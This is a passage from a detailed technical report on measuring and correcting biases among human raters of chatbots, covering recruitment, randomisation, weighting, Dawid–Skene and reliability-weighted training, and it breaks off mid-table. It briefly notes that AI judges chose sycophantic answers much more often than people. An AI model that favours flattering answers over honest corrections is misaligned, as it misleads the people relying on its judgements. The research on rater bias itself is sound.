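A team that tests for many biases will probably find some that don't exist. If no bias exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one result below the usual 5% threshold is 34% with 8 tests and 64% with 20, as Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) note in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. A team testing the 3,360 cells in the Bing example should expect about 168 false alarms if no bias exists.

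The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses many real biases. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a team reports. The team ranks its p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% × rank/number of tests. It finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its limit, then reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

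Suppose eight tests give these results:

| Test | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.001 | 0.00625 |
| Time of day | 0.008 | 0.0125 |
| Raters' beliefs | 0.017 | 0.01875 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Left side of screen | 0.048 | 0.03125 |
| Other three tests | 0.20 or more | 0.0375 to 0.05 |

Without a correction, the team would report five biases. It would report only the top three with Benjamini–Hochberg, and only country with Bonferroni. Rastogi and colleagues also used Benjamini–Hochberg, and only two of their eight significant pairs of traits remained significant.

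Gelman and colleagues prefer partial pooling to either correction. They compared the methods on a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without a correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. These corrections leave the estimates unchanged and require stronger evidence for significance, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other. The groups with the least data often produce the most extreme estimates, and partial pooling also counteracts this exaggeration. However, it relies more on the model, which assumes that the groups are broadly similar.

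Whichever method a team uses, it shouldn't count statistically insignificant biases as zero in the composite, because the least-studied rater pools would then get the best scores.

### Uncertainty and weights in the total

Some composites are too high even when a pool has no bias. If an unbiased pool is scored on eight measures, each with a standard error of 2 points, the largest estimate will typically be about 3.5 points from zero, and the average distance from zero will be about 1.6. With a quarter of the data, both figures would double, so a small pool would look more biased than a large one. A team can allow for this by shuffling the raters' traits and working conditions, recalculating the composite on the shuffled data, and checking how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones.

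The decision also has to account for the uncertainty. In the bullet-point example, removing the bias turned A's 12-point lead into a 5-point deficit. If the estimated taste of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.05 and A's original lead has a standard error of 5 points, the deficit has a standard error of about 6.6 points. The chance that B is actually ahead is then roughly 79%, which justifies collecting more ratings but not announcing a new winner.

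The choice of weights can also change the result. Suppose one vendor's raters have a bias of 2 points from their age mix and 8 from their working hours, while another's have biases of 6 and 3. With equal weights, the second vendor has the lower total bias, 4.5 points compared with 5. If age counts for 60% of the total, the first vendor has the lower bias, 4.4 points compared with 4.8. The OECD recommends recalculating a composite with different weights, units and methods of combination, and with single components left out. In this example, the choice of vendor depends on whether age counts for more than about 56%, so the team should discuss how much weight age deserves instead of relying on the total.

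### No validated composite

There appears to be no published composite score for bias among human raters, and no evidence that any such score predicts harm to a trained model or its users. The nearest equivalent is a set of robustness scores by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, which summarise how easily selected changes to the votes alter a leaderboard's top places, the statistically clear differences between its models and their overall order. These scores measure fragility rather than bias, so a leaderboard whose voters all strongly preferred long answers could still get an excellent score if the gaps between its models were wide.

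To validate a composite, researchers could draw several sets of ratings with different mixes of raters from one large dataset, score each set, and train the same model on each. A fresh sample of the target population would then compare the resulting models. If the composite is useful, the sets with worse scores should produce models that people like less. With ten sets, the correlation between the scores and people's preferences would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a convincing test would probably need dozens of training runs. Reporting the biases separately, along with their joint effect on the final result, involves no weights to validate.

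## Collecting ratings so that less bias enters

A team that knows which biases could change its result can design the collection to limit them. Some design changes remove a source of bias, such as an AI suggestion on the rater's screen. Others spread the bias evenly across the systems so that it doesn't favour any of them. There is good evidence for most of the biases these changes address, but researchers have rarely run the same project with and without a change to measure its effect.

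### Recruiting raters

Stratified recruitment corrects an unrepresentative mix of raters. The team divides the target population into groups, for example by age and country, sets a quota for each, and stops accepting people from a group once its quota is full. If the groups rate differently, setting the quotas in proportion to the groups' shares of the population removes the bias that comes from the mix, which follows from arithmetic. But the people who fill a quota may not be typical of their group, and quotas for age and country don't guarantee a representative mix of other traits.

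Ordinary quotas can miss traits such as attitudes to AI. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than enthusiasts did. About half the participants were other American Prolific workers who had not taken the earlier attitude survey, and they missed errors about as often as the enthusiasts did. Raters in an ordinary pool may therefore trust AI more than a team expects.

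Beck and colleagues recommend measuring relevant attitudes in advance and choosing a diverse sample. If the relevant attitudes are unknown, they suggest recruiting a large and demographically varied group. Measuring attitudes in advance can lose many participants. In their study, only 39% of the people invited back a week after the attitude survey completed the task.

Entry requirements also affect who does the rating. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that many projects accept only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks, a total that takes more than two months of work to reach. In its experiments on two text-labelling tasks, less experienced workers could also produce good labels, though this depended on the task. A team should test whether a high threshold improves its ratings before excluding newcomers.

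### Random order and balanced sides

Showing each rater the items in a separate random order stops anchoring, contrast and drift during a session from consistently favouring one system, although items can still influence each other. Thomas and colleagues also recommend mixing search queries within a session, so that neighbouring documents are clearly different and raters judge each one more on its own merits. However, Bing already mixed its queries, and the first label still influenced later ones.

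Showing each system equally often on each side keeps raters' preference for the left or right from favoring either system. Suppose 10% of raters always click the left-hand answer and the rest prefer chatbot A 60% of the time. A wins 64% of comparisons when it is on the left and 54% when it is on the right. With balanced sides, it wins 59%.

Neither chatbot now benefits from its position, but a tenth of the votes still don't depend on the answers. These votes pull the result from 60% towards 50%, and a reward model trained on individual votes would be trained on them as if they were real preferences. The team needs several raters for each arrangement to get a reliable verdict on a particular pair of answers.

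Each system also needs to appear equally often on each side within each type of prompt. If A is on the left for every coding question and on the right for everything else, a preference for the left side may cancel out in the totals but still favour A in the coding results.

The evidence for balancing is stronger than for most remedies, since Thomas and colleagues measured the side effect by swapping the same pages.

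### Timing and overlap

Releasing all systems' items at the same time prevents the hour, the weekday or a change in standards from favouring one system. Thomas and colleagues recommend this because of the timing effects they saw at Bing, but did not test how well it works. It helps only if raters draw from one shuffled queue, because if system A's items are at the front, raters will finish them first.

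A company that runs tests every day could release work at the same local time each day. That would still leave the weekday effect, which Thomas and colleagues estimate could help or hurt a system by up to 2 points.

Projects that can't collect all their ratings at once can have people rate some items in more than one batch. As with the reference models on Arena, a change in these items' scores points to a change in the raters or their circumstances.

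To detect small shifts in ratings over time, a team needs a fairly large set of answers rated in both periods. Suppose it collects one rating of each of 100 answers in March and another in June, and rating errors are independent with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval for the average shift would extend 5.5 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 2 points either side would take about 770 answers.

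### Practice items and session limits

Practice items are meant to reduce anchoring on the first item. Raters judge a few examples before the real ones, and the team later discards those practice ratings. The main evidence for this comes from Bing, where the first label's influence faded after about ten ratings. Nobody seems to have tested whether discarding practice ratings improves the final scores.

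The effect at Bing recurred in each session, so practice on the first day alone would not be enough. Every rater's practice items also need to cover the same range of quality. In the experiment by Scholer and colleagues, starting with 20 good or bad documents changed people's later ratings, so a careless choice of practice items could create the bias that practice is supposed to prevent.

Limits on session length are meant to reduce fatigue. Scores at Bing rose by about 0.013 points with each rating already given, or 1.3 points after 100 ratings. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a cap on ratings per session or day may be worthwhile, but did not test one.

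A cap on session length could easily help less than expected. Many raters on Microsoft's platform switched between kinds of task within minutes, so someone who reaches the limit on one project may move to another and come back just as tired. Shorter sessions also mean more sessions, each with a new first item that can anchor later ratings.

### Hiding AI suggestions until the rater has answered

Hiding a suggestion prevents it from anchoring the rater's first answer. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, raters who could not see the AI's suggestions chose far fewer of them. These raters were crowdworkers, and the researchers note that experts might be less susceptible to anchoring.

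The experiment didn't test showing raters the suggestion after they had answered and letting them change their answer. A team that does this should save both answers, since the first records what the rater thought without the suggestion and the second may correct an oversight. Raters may also stick to their first answer. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Eickhoff in which people rated documents based on fake descriptions and did not adjust their ratings when they saw the real content.

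Other people's ratings should stay hidden too. In another of Eickhoff's experiments, raters followed the judgements of other raters who did not exist.

For projects that have to show suggestions from the start, Beck and colleagues propose having one group find errors and another correct them, so reporting an error creates no extra work for the person who finds it. They did not test this arrangement.

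### The twelve-question checklist

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, adapted a checklist for business decisions by Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony. These are its questions in shortened form:

| Bias | Question about the task |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Do raters gain anything by judging some items differently? |
| Affect heuristic | Could liking an item sway the rating? |
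| Groupthink | Can raters see what other people thought? |
| Salience | Could eye-catching details sway the rating? |
| Confirmation bias | Could existing beliefs sway the rating? |
| Availability | Is the subject likely to bring stereotypes to mind? |
| Anchoring | Could raters focus too much on one reference point? |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information sway the rating? |
| Sunk cost | Do raters know at the start how long the task takes? |
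| Overconfidence | Could raters overestimate their ability to do the task? |
| Disaster neglect | Do raters know the consequences of doing badly? |
| Loss aversion | Could raters suspect that they won't be paid fairly? |

The last four questions are partly about who takes the job and who finishes it. For example, if workers fear that a company will reject their work without paying, some will avoid the task or leave early, which changes the mix of raters.

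A team should ideally go through the checklist before collecting ratings. For each bias that seems possible, it can measure the bias, change the task to reduce it, or document it for later users of the data. To measure the affect heuristic, for example, it could ask raters how much they like each item. Draws and colleagues recommend setting a threshold for unacceptable bias in advance. They also recommend using the checklist with a broader description of the dataset, because the checklist does not specify how to measure or fix each bias and has no question about the time of day or the raters' demographics.

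They tried it on a task in which workers judged how strongly search results supported or opposed one side of a debate, such as whether zoos should exist. In a pilot with 109 workers, agreement was low (alpha = 0.21). Workers' opinions correlated with their average label at 0.27, which the researchers took as a sign of confirmation bias. Workers' first label correlated with the average of the rest at 0.31, which they took as a sign of anchoring. The second correlation could also come from workers' habits or from differences between the two topics, since each worker saw only one.

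The researchers then removed ambiguous search results, required workers to have better work records, recruited from more countries and expanded from two topics to nine. Agreement rose to 0.79, and the two correlations fell to −0.07 and 0.04. Because they made these changes together, nobody can tell which one helped. The second round had only 56 workers, so the fall in the anchoring correlation could be due to chance, and the fall in the other correlation is barely statistically significant.

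Removing ambiguous items is also a questionable fix for chatbot ratings. It may raise agreement among raters, but the company would not learn how its chatbot handles ambiguous questions.

Draws and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 papers from a crowdsourcing conference. They could not rule out anchoring in 22 of them or confirmation bias in 16, but only eight papers discussed any of the possible biases. These counts show how often researchers overlook the issue, but they don't measure how often the biases occurred.

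### Reminders and other prompts

Research on prompts for opinionated raters mostly starts with *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2019). In the earlier *LimitBias!*, the same researchers compared workers' opinions with their judgements of whether text on those topics was biased. *Demographic Biases of Crowd Workers in Key Opinion Leaders Finding* (2021) reports that workers with strong opinions gave biased labels. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) reports that two prompts reduced the bias. One made workers aware that they might be biased, and the other asked them to think about how other workers would respond.

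Nobody seems to have replicated this with ratings of chatbot answers. A reminder is easy to add, but raters who are told about their bias might overcorrect and mark down answers they agree with. A team can check for this by giving the reminder to a random half of its raters and repeating the belief-by-stance test in each half.

*Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) turns the second prompt into a method. It asks raters what they believe others would answer, on the hypothesis that these beliefs are more representative than the raters' own judgements. The image-safety study by Rastogi and colleagues gives this hypothesis some support, since gender and ethnic gaps shrank when people judged how harmful others would find an image.

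But a smaller gap does not necessarily mean a more accurate rating. If people share a mistaken idea of what others think, their guesses can agree and still be wrong. The question is also unsuitable if the company wants to know which answer each rater personally prefers.

Ordinary instructions can matter as much as a special prompt. *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* describes a 2022 study by Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues in which political alignment affected whether people recognised a statement as an argument, and the size of the effect depended on the instructions. A team could pilot several versions of its instructions and compare the gaps between groups. It would still need an independent check on which version is right, since the smallest gap may come from instructions that tell everyone to ignore a real problem.

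### Bonuses and screening

The performance bonus that had no consistent effect in the emissions experiment may have been too small to matter. It averaged 7.5 pence per participant, compared with a basic fee of £1.95. Participants may also have been trying hard already and failing because the task was difficult. Beck and colleagues note that some earlier studies found that performance pay increased engagement, while others found no effect.

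Bonuses are harder to justify when a question has no right answer. If a company paid extra for agreeing with the majority, raters would have a reason to guess what others will choose. Agreement would rise, but minority tastes would disappear from the data.

Screening raters for reasoning ability is another doubtful remedy. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten people a 20-question rationality test, then had them judge whether GPT-4 had answered other rationality questions correctly. When they judged the same answers again, the high scorers kept 92% of their verdicts and the low scorers kept 45%. The high scorers disagreed with an expert 8% of the time, and the low scorers 34%.

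People who are good at such questions will be better at marking them, so the result may not extend to judging which answer is kinder or more useful. A single PhD student supplied the expert verdicts. The paper also describes the groups inconsistently, at one point calling them legal experts and the general population. The 45% figure is oddly low, since tossing a coin both times would leave about 50% of verdicts unchanged, and people who matched the expert 66% of the time in each round should have kept at least 55% on average.

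Ghafouri and colleagues found no trait that clearly predicted inconsistency among 97 raters, though their study did not include this test. Screening for specific skills makes sense when the task has right answers, such as checking code. When raters are giving preferences, screening may remove part of the target population without making the remaining ratings more accurate.

### A plan for 2,000 comparisons

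Suppose a company wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, its adult users prefer, and can pay for 2,000 comparisons. Fifty raters could make 40 each:

| Use | Per rater | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, not counted | 4 | 200 | 10% |
| Main comparisons of A and B | 30 | 1,500 | 75% |
| Repeats | 3 | 150 | 7.5% |
| Reference pairs | 3 | 150 | 7.5% |

If 40% of users are under 35, 36% are between 35 and 54, and 24% are older, the company recruits 20, 18 and 12 raters from these groups. Within each group, it includes both light and heavy chatbot users. It asks about their beliefs a week before the task. If 39% return for the task, as in the emissions experiment, it needs to survey about 130 people to get these 50 raters.

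Both chatbots answer the same 750 prompts from real use, and the company saves the answers. Two raters judge each pair of answers. One sees chatbot A's answer on the left, and the other sees it on the right. The raters don't see chatbot names, AI suggestions or other people's ratings. Every rater gets a fixed fee.

Each rater does 20 comparisons one morning and 20 on the evening of another day. The order of the two sessions is random, as is the order of the main comparisons. Each session starts with two practice comparisons rather than ten, because ten would take up half the session. The fading anchoring effect at Bing also involved scores on a scale, so it may matter less for comparisons.

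The second session repeats three comparisons from the first, with at least 20 others in between. For half of the 150 repeats, the company swaps the sides on which the two responses appear. If raters change their minds much more often after a swap, some of them are probably choosing by position. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 repeats per rater, but keeping repeats at the same share of the work would then require 200 comparisons per rater, and the budget would cover only ten people. With three repeats per rater, the company can measure how consistent the pool is but can't identify individual unreliable raters.

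The reference pairs are 15 saved pairs of answers from two older chatbots, each judged by ten raters. The company can reuse them in its next project to check whether raters' preferences have changed. With 150 votes in each project, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate, so only a large shift would be obvious. If the company doesn't plan to repeat the check, it should collect 150 more votes on A and B instead.

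Suppose two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.02 and two votes on the same pair of answers have a correlation of 0.2. Ignoring ties, the 95% interval for A's win rate would be about ±3.4 percentage points. Using all 2,000 comparisons for A and B would narrow this only to ±3.1 points, so the checks reduce precision only slightly. If A's true win rate is 55%, the company has about an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For the 12 oldest raters alone, the interval would be about ±7 points, too wide to show a modest preference.

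If the result is too close to call, the company should recruit new raters. Another 1,500 main comparisons would narrow the overall interval to 2.4 points either side if 50 new raters made them, compared with 2.8 points if the original 50 did.

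## Correcting ratings after collection

Careful collection doesn't remove every bias, and many teams use ratings that someone else collected. Teams can adjust ratings after collection, but every adjustment relies on something the ratings don't contain, such as the makeup of the target population or an assumption about which raters are right. An adjustment can also fit the ratings better without improving the chatbot or ranking built from them.

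### Post-stratification

Post-stratification gives each rating a weight equal to its group's share of the target population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose a team compares models A and B:

| Age group | Prefer A | Share of raters | Share of population | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Old | 40% | 30% | 70% | 2.33 |

Without weights, A gets 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of the votes and wins. With weights, A gets 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% and loses.

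The weighted figure is less precise because it depends heavily on the 30% of raters who are old. With 1,000 independent votes, its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 50%, so chance could just barely explain B's lead. The votes carry as much information as 568 votes from a pool with the right age mix. If only 10 of the 1,000 raters were old, each would have a weight of 70, and the votes would carry as much information as about 20. If none were old, weighting could not correct for their absence. Teams can cap large weights or merge small groups, but this brings back some of the bias.

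Weighting can also make the result less accurate if the raters are not typical of their group. Suppose the older people who sign up to rate chatbots prefer A 40% of the time, but older people in general prefer it 55% of the time. The correct figure for the population is then 56.5%, so the weighted 46% is further off than the original 54%.

Combining several traits makes it more likely that some groups will have no raters. For HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues avoid this by weighting age, ethnicity and politics separately, which requires ten population shares instead of one for each of 36 combinations. Researchers would need a new random sample of the population to find out whether the weighted ranking is closer to the truth.

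*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to training data by copying labels from under-represented groups. If each tweet has six labels from group A and three from group B, and the population is evenly split, the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each label from group B appears twice.

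They tested this on 3,000 tweets with simulated raters. Group A was less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and group B more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points depending on the run. They then trained a text classifier on each set of labels and compared its predicted probabilities with the share of raters who had found each tweet offensive. The error grew as the gap between the groups widened when the classifier was trained on the unbalanced labels, but stayed close to the error from a representative pool when it was trained on the copied labels.

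The classifier's accuracy on yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, and for hate speech, which was rarer, there was a clear benefit only on ambiguous tweets. The simulated raters were typical of their groups by design, so the experiment could not test what happens when volunteers are unusual for their groups. It shows a better fit to a population's ratings, but it does not show that a chatbot would improve.

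### Subtracting rater and circumstance effects

A team can also subtract the rater and circumstance effects that a mixed-effects model estimates. For example, if a rater scores answers 6 points lower than average and evening ratings run 2 points high, that rater's evening rating of 58 becomes 58 + 6 − 2 = 62. The correction for drift on Arena worked in a similar way, using unchanged models as the reference.

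Subtracting an effect is reasonable if it comes from a circumstance that the team doesn't want to measure, such as the time of day or a lenient rater who happened to get one model's answers. It is riskier when the effect could reflect raters' opinions. Suppose 80 raters give a set of posts an average of 30 for harm, and 20 raters from the group that the posts insult give them 70. The overall average is 38. After the team adjusts for each rater's baseline, both groups average 38. If half the target population belongs to the insulted group, the right figure is 50, but post-stratification can't recover it because the adjustment has removed the difference between the groups.

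A team should therefore reweight for differences between people before it subtracts anything, and keep the original ratings. It also needs to consider why a rater is unusual. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters could flip 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. They recommend excluding or downweighting ratings that reflect no preference, fixing the question if raters misunderstood it, and keeping real preferences even when they are unpopular.

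The case for subtracting each rater's baseline is mainly statistical, and it is strongest when different raters scored different models. Nobody seems to have shown that this correction produces a better chatbot.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

When several people label each item, a team can estimate which of them are reliable without knowing the right answers. The classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, works as follows:

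1. Take the majority label for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Calculate how often each rater gives each label when the presumed truth is A, and when it is B.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is really A or B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities instead of firm labels, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is t is proportional to

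π_t × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

where π_t is how common label t is overall, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability that the first rater gives label y₁ when the truth is t. Suppose A and B are equally common. Two raters who are right 90% of the time choose A, and three who are right 60% of the time choose B. The odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1)² × (0.4/0.6)³ = 24 to 1, although B won the vote.

Dawid–Skene can use raters who are usually wrong, by treating their votes as evidence for the opposite label. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of whom were hostile. With three labels per product, majority voting was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. When mediocre raters replaced the hostile ones, Dawid–Skene's advantage fell to about 3 percentage points. It can also do worse than majority voting if its assumptions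 fail. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which some raters are experts on only one type of item, and the method weights their labels heavily on the other type too.

### When most raters share a bias

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose seven of ten raters always choose the longer answer, while the other three always choose the more accurate one:

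| Pairs | Seven raters choose | Three raters choose | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in which the longer answer is more accurate | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| 50 in which the shorter answer is more accurate | Longer | Shorter | Longer |

The seven biased raters always choose the longer answer, so the majority does too. Judged by agreement with the majority, they appear 100% reliable, while the three careful raters appear 50% reliable, no better than chance, so the method ignores the careful raters. Starting from a different first guess wouldn't solve the problem, because the votes are far more probable if three raters are guessing than if seven are.

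In simulations, *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) likewise found that a high proportion of inaccurate raters makes the inferred weights unreliable. Adding raters can also make a simple majority vote worse. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) ran experiments in which raters looked for things that were sometimes very rare or very common. Groups usually beat individuals but could do worse where individuals were wrong more often than right, which the paper explains with the same arithmetic.

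On questions of taste, the outvoted raters may not be wrong. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, argues that majority votes and agreement scores push out minority views. Estimating reliability from items with known answers would avoid rewarding raters for agreeing with the majority, but questions of taste have no known answers.

### Reliability weights in chatbot training

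Two recent methods use estimates of rater reliability to train language models, and researchers tested the models trained with each. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They dropped pairs that Dawid–Skene classified as ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

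They combined this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Its score on a second test, Arena-Hard, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5 7B's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, so the method doesn't always help.

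Most of the gain for Llama came from the Dawid–Skene step, which also raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. Some of the discarded pairs were probably noise, but others may have been real disagreements between groups. Huang and colleagues also report that most of the lowest reliability scores belonged to people who had rated very few pairs, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the rater was careless.

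Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, compare each rating with the model in training instead of with other raters' votes. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability p and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is correct is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

When p = 0.3, w is 79% for a rater with reliability 0.9 but 39% for one with reliability 0.6. The method then updates each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels. With MultiPref, the method raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%.

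Knowing who gave each rating may not explain much of this improvement. On a different dataset, which had no rater identities, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person, and the score of another model, Mistral 7B, rose by 7 points. The gain also depended on the settings, ranging from 1.6 to 4.9 points with other starting reliabilities or update speeds.

These results are evidence that the methods produce better final models, at least according to an AI judge, but not that they remove a shared bias. If the raters, the model in training and the judge all favor long answers, RE-PO will give more weight to the raters who share that preference, and the judge may score the resulting model higher. Adjusting for length addresses only one such preference. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if the starting model were badly misaligned.

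### Models that keep raters or groups separate

Another approach is to predict how different people would rate an item instead of reducing their ratings to one label. In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained neural networks to predict each rater's labels as a separate task, with most of each network shared across raters. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed the same year, also lets the developer choose whose predicted ratings count. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of women and 40% of men would call a comment toxic. A jury of three women and nine men averages 47.5%, while one with six women and six men averages 55%, so the choice of jury determines whether a majority finds the comment toxic.

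This amounts to post-stratifying predictions, which works even for comments that nobody has rated. But the predictions have to be accurate, and the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues described earlier found that demographics did little to predict the ratings of new people.

Newer models need less data from each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward models, which learn a few basic scores that everyone shares and combine them differently for each rater. A model with five basic scores needs to learn only five weights for a new rater. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) instead uses an AI to estimate each group's ratings and spends the budget for human ratings where the AI's errors are largest. In two rating tasks, this reduced the error for the groups that were hardest to predict. The improvement was in estimates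 of people's ratings, not in a finished chatbot. The method did not model combinations of traits, which would need more ratings.

A developer who trains a chatbot on such predictions can check which group's views the chatbot's answers match more often. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a score for this. If a chatbot's answers match one group's majority on 48 questions, the other group's on 32 and neither on 20, its agreement with the first group is 48/80 = 0.6, where 0.5 means that it favours neither group. Measuring the score before and after a correction would show whether the correction affected the final model.

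### Combining group models in *Whose Preferences?*

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested whether weighting groups equally helps with combinations of traits. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as one about women and one about Catholics. The workers judged whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other, and guessed what the average American would say.

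The researchers added ratings from an earlier study and trained separate classifiers on the guesses of nine groups: men, women, White people, non-White people, people under 38, people aged 38 and over, Democrats, Republicans and independents. The nine classifiers then voted on each pair of comments. For comparison, the researchers trained one classifier on everyone's ratings together, which gave more influence to groups that had supplied more ratings.

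The combined classifiers predicted ratings significantly better than the single classifier for 9 of 24 groups defined by gender, race, age and politics, and never significantly worse. For White independent women aged 38 and over, balanced accuracy rose from 63.2% to 69.6%, where 50% is chance. In three of the nine groups, the single classifier had been below chance and the combined classifiers only raised accuracy to between 50% and 55%. One of these three groups, non-White Republican women aged 38 and over, had only five raters. The other six improvements were also among people aged 38 and over, and combining classifiers made no difference for younger people as a whole.

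Equal weighting may not be the reason for the improvement. Nine classifiers that vote together often do better than one, even if their training data are split at random. Each group's classifier also usually predicted that group's ratings no better than the other groups' classifiers did, which is odd if it had learned the group's distinctive views. A fairer test would compare these classifiers with nine trained on randomly chosen raters, like the shuffled groups that Orlikowski and colleagues used.

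Lerner and colleagues did not train a moderation system or chatbot on these predictions, so they showed only a better fit to ratings. Because the classifiers learned from guesses about the average American, the result concerns what groups think others believe, which may differ from the groups' own views.

### Varying the assumed rationality of raters

Reward models usually assume that everyone follows their preferences equally closely. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula with an added parameter β, called rationality:

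P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. When the reward model starts out indifferent between the answers, the suspicious choice therefore has about a twentieth of the influence.

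D depends on which answer the rater chose. On a question that tends to lead people into an error, a rater who avoids the error keeps full weight.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy. Each had a right answer and a biased one. No people rated them for this study. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer a set proportion of the time, fitted a reward model and used it to train Mistral 7B. On the larger dataset, with about 29,000 questions, the trained models gave the right answer this often on new questions:

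| Biased choices for each right one in training | Fixed β | Varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The original model scored 42.4%. When biased choices outnumbered right ones three to one, ordinary training almost eliminated right answers, while the new method scored 25 points higher than the original model. Other fixed values of β were no better than the standard value of 1, which makes sense because changing β equally for all comparisons doesn't change which ones count more. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not change significantly.

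The evidence from a smaller dataset, with only 21 test questions, was weaker. The method scored 49.2%, compared with about 10% for ordinary training, but its 8-point gain over the original model was not statistically significant.

Unlike Dawid–Skene, this method can overrule a biased majority because it also uses an AI judge's opinion. If biased choices outnumber right ones by three to one, the right answer has the greater initial influence when its β is more than three times as large. But the method depends on the judge being right. Compared with ordinary training, results improved by more than 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four it detected with under 55% accuracy. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose θ and k and to correct the judge where it was consistently backwards.

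This is direct evidence of a better final model, but the ratings were simulated and the questions had intended answers. In ordinary chatbot rating, the judge may have its own biases. The AI judges described earlier chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did, so a similar judge might discount people who preferred an honest correction. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI decides that someone's stated preference isn't their true one. They argue that the method is justified for errors that psychologists have documented for decades, but that argument doesn't apply to a rater who simply likes short answers.

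### Adjusting rankings for length and formatting

Leaderboards can adjust for the style of answers, which Li and colleagues introduced on Chatbot Arena in 2024. The adjustment adds style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁ × difference in bold text + γ₂ × difference in length + …

The site then ranks models by s, the strength that remains after the model has accounted for style.

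Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. When they adjusted only for formatting, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning. When they also adjusted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase was 11%, equivalent to a 52.6% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, or about 18 Elo points. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds. The separate figures are uncertain because long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists.

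The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which adjusts for length and formatting by default, shows how much is at stake. These were some of its rankings on 27 July 2026:

| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
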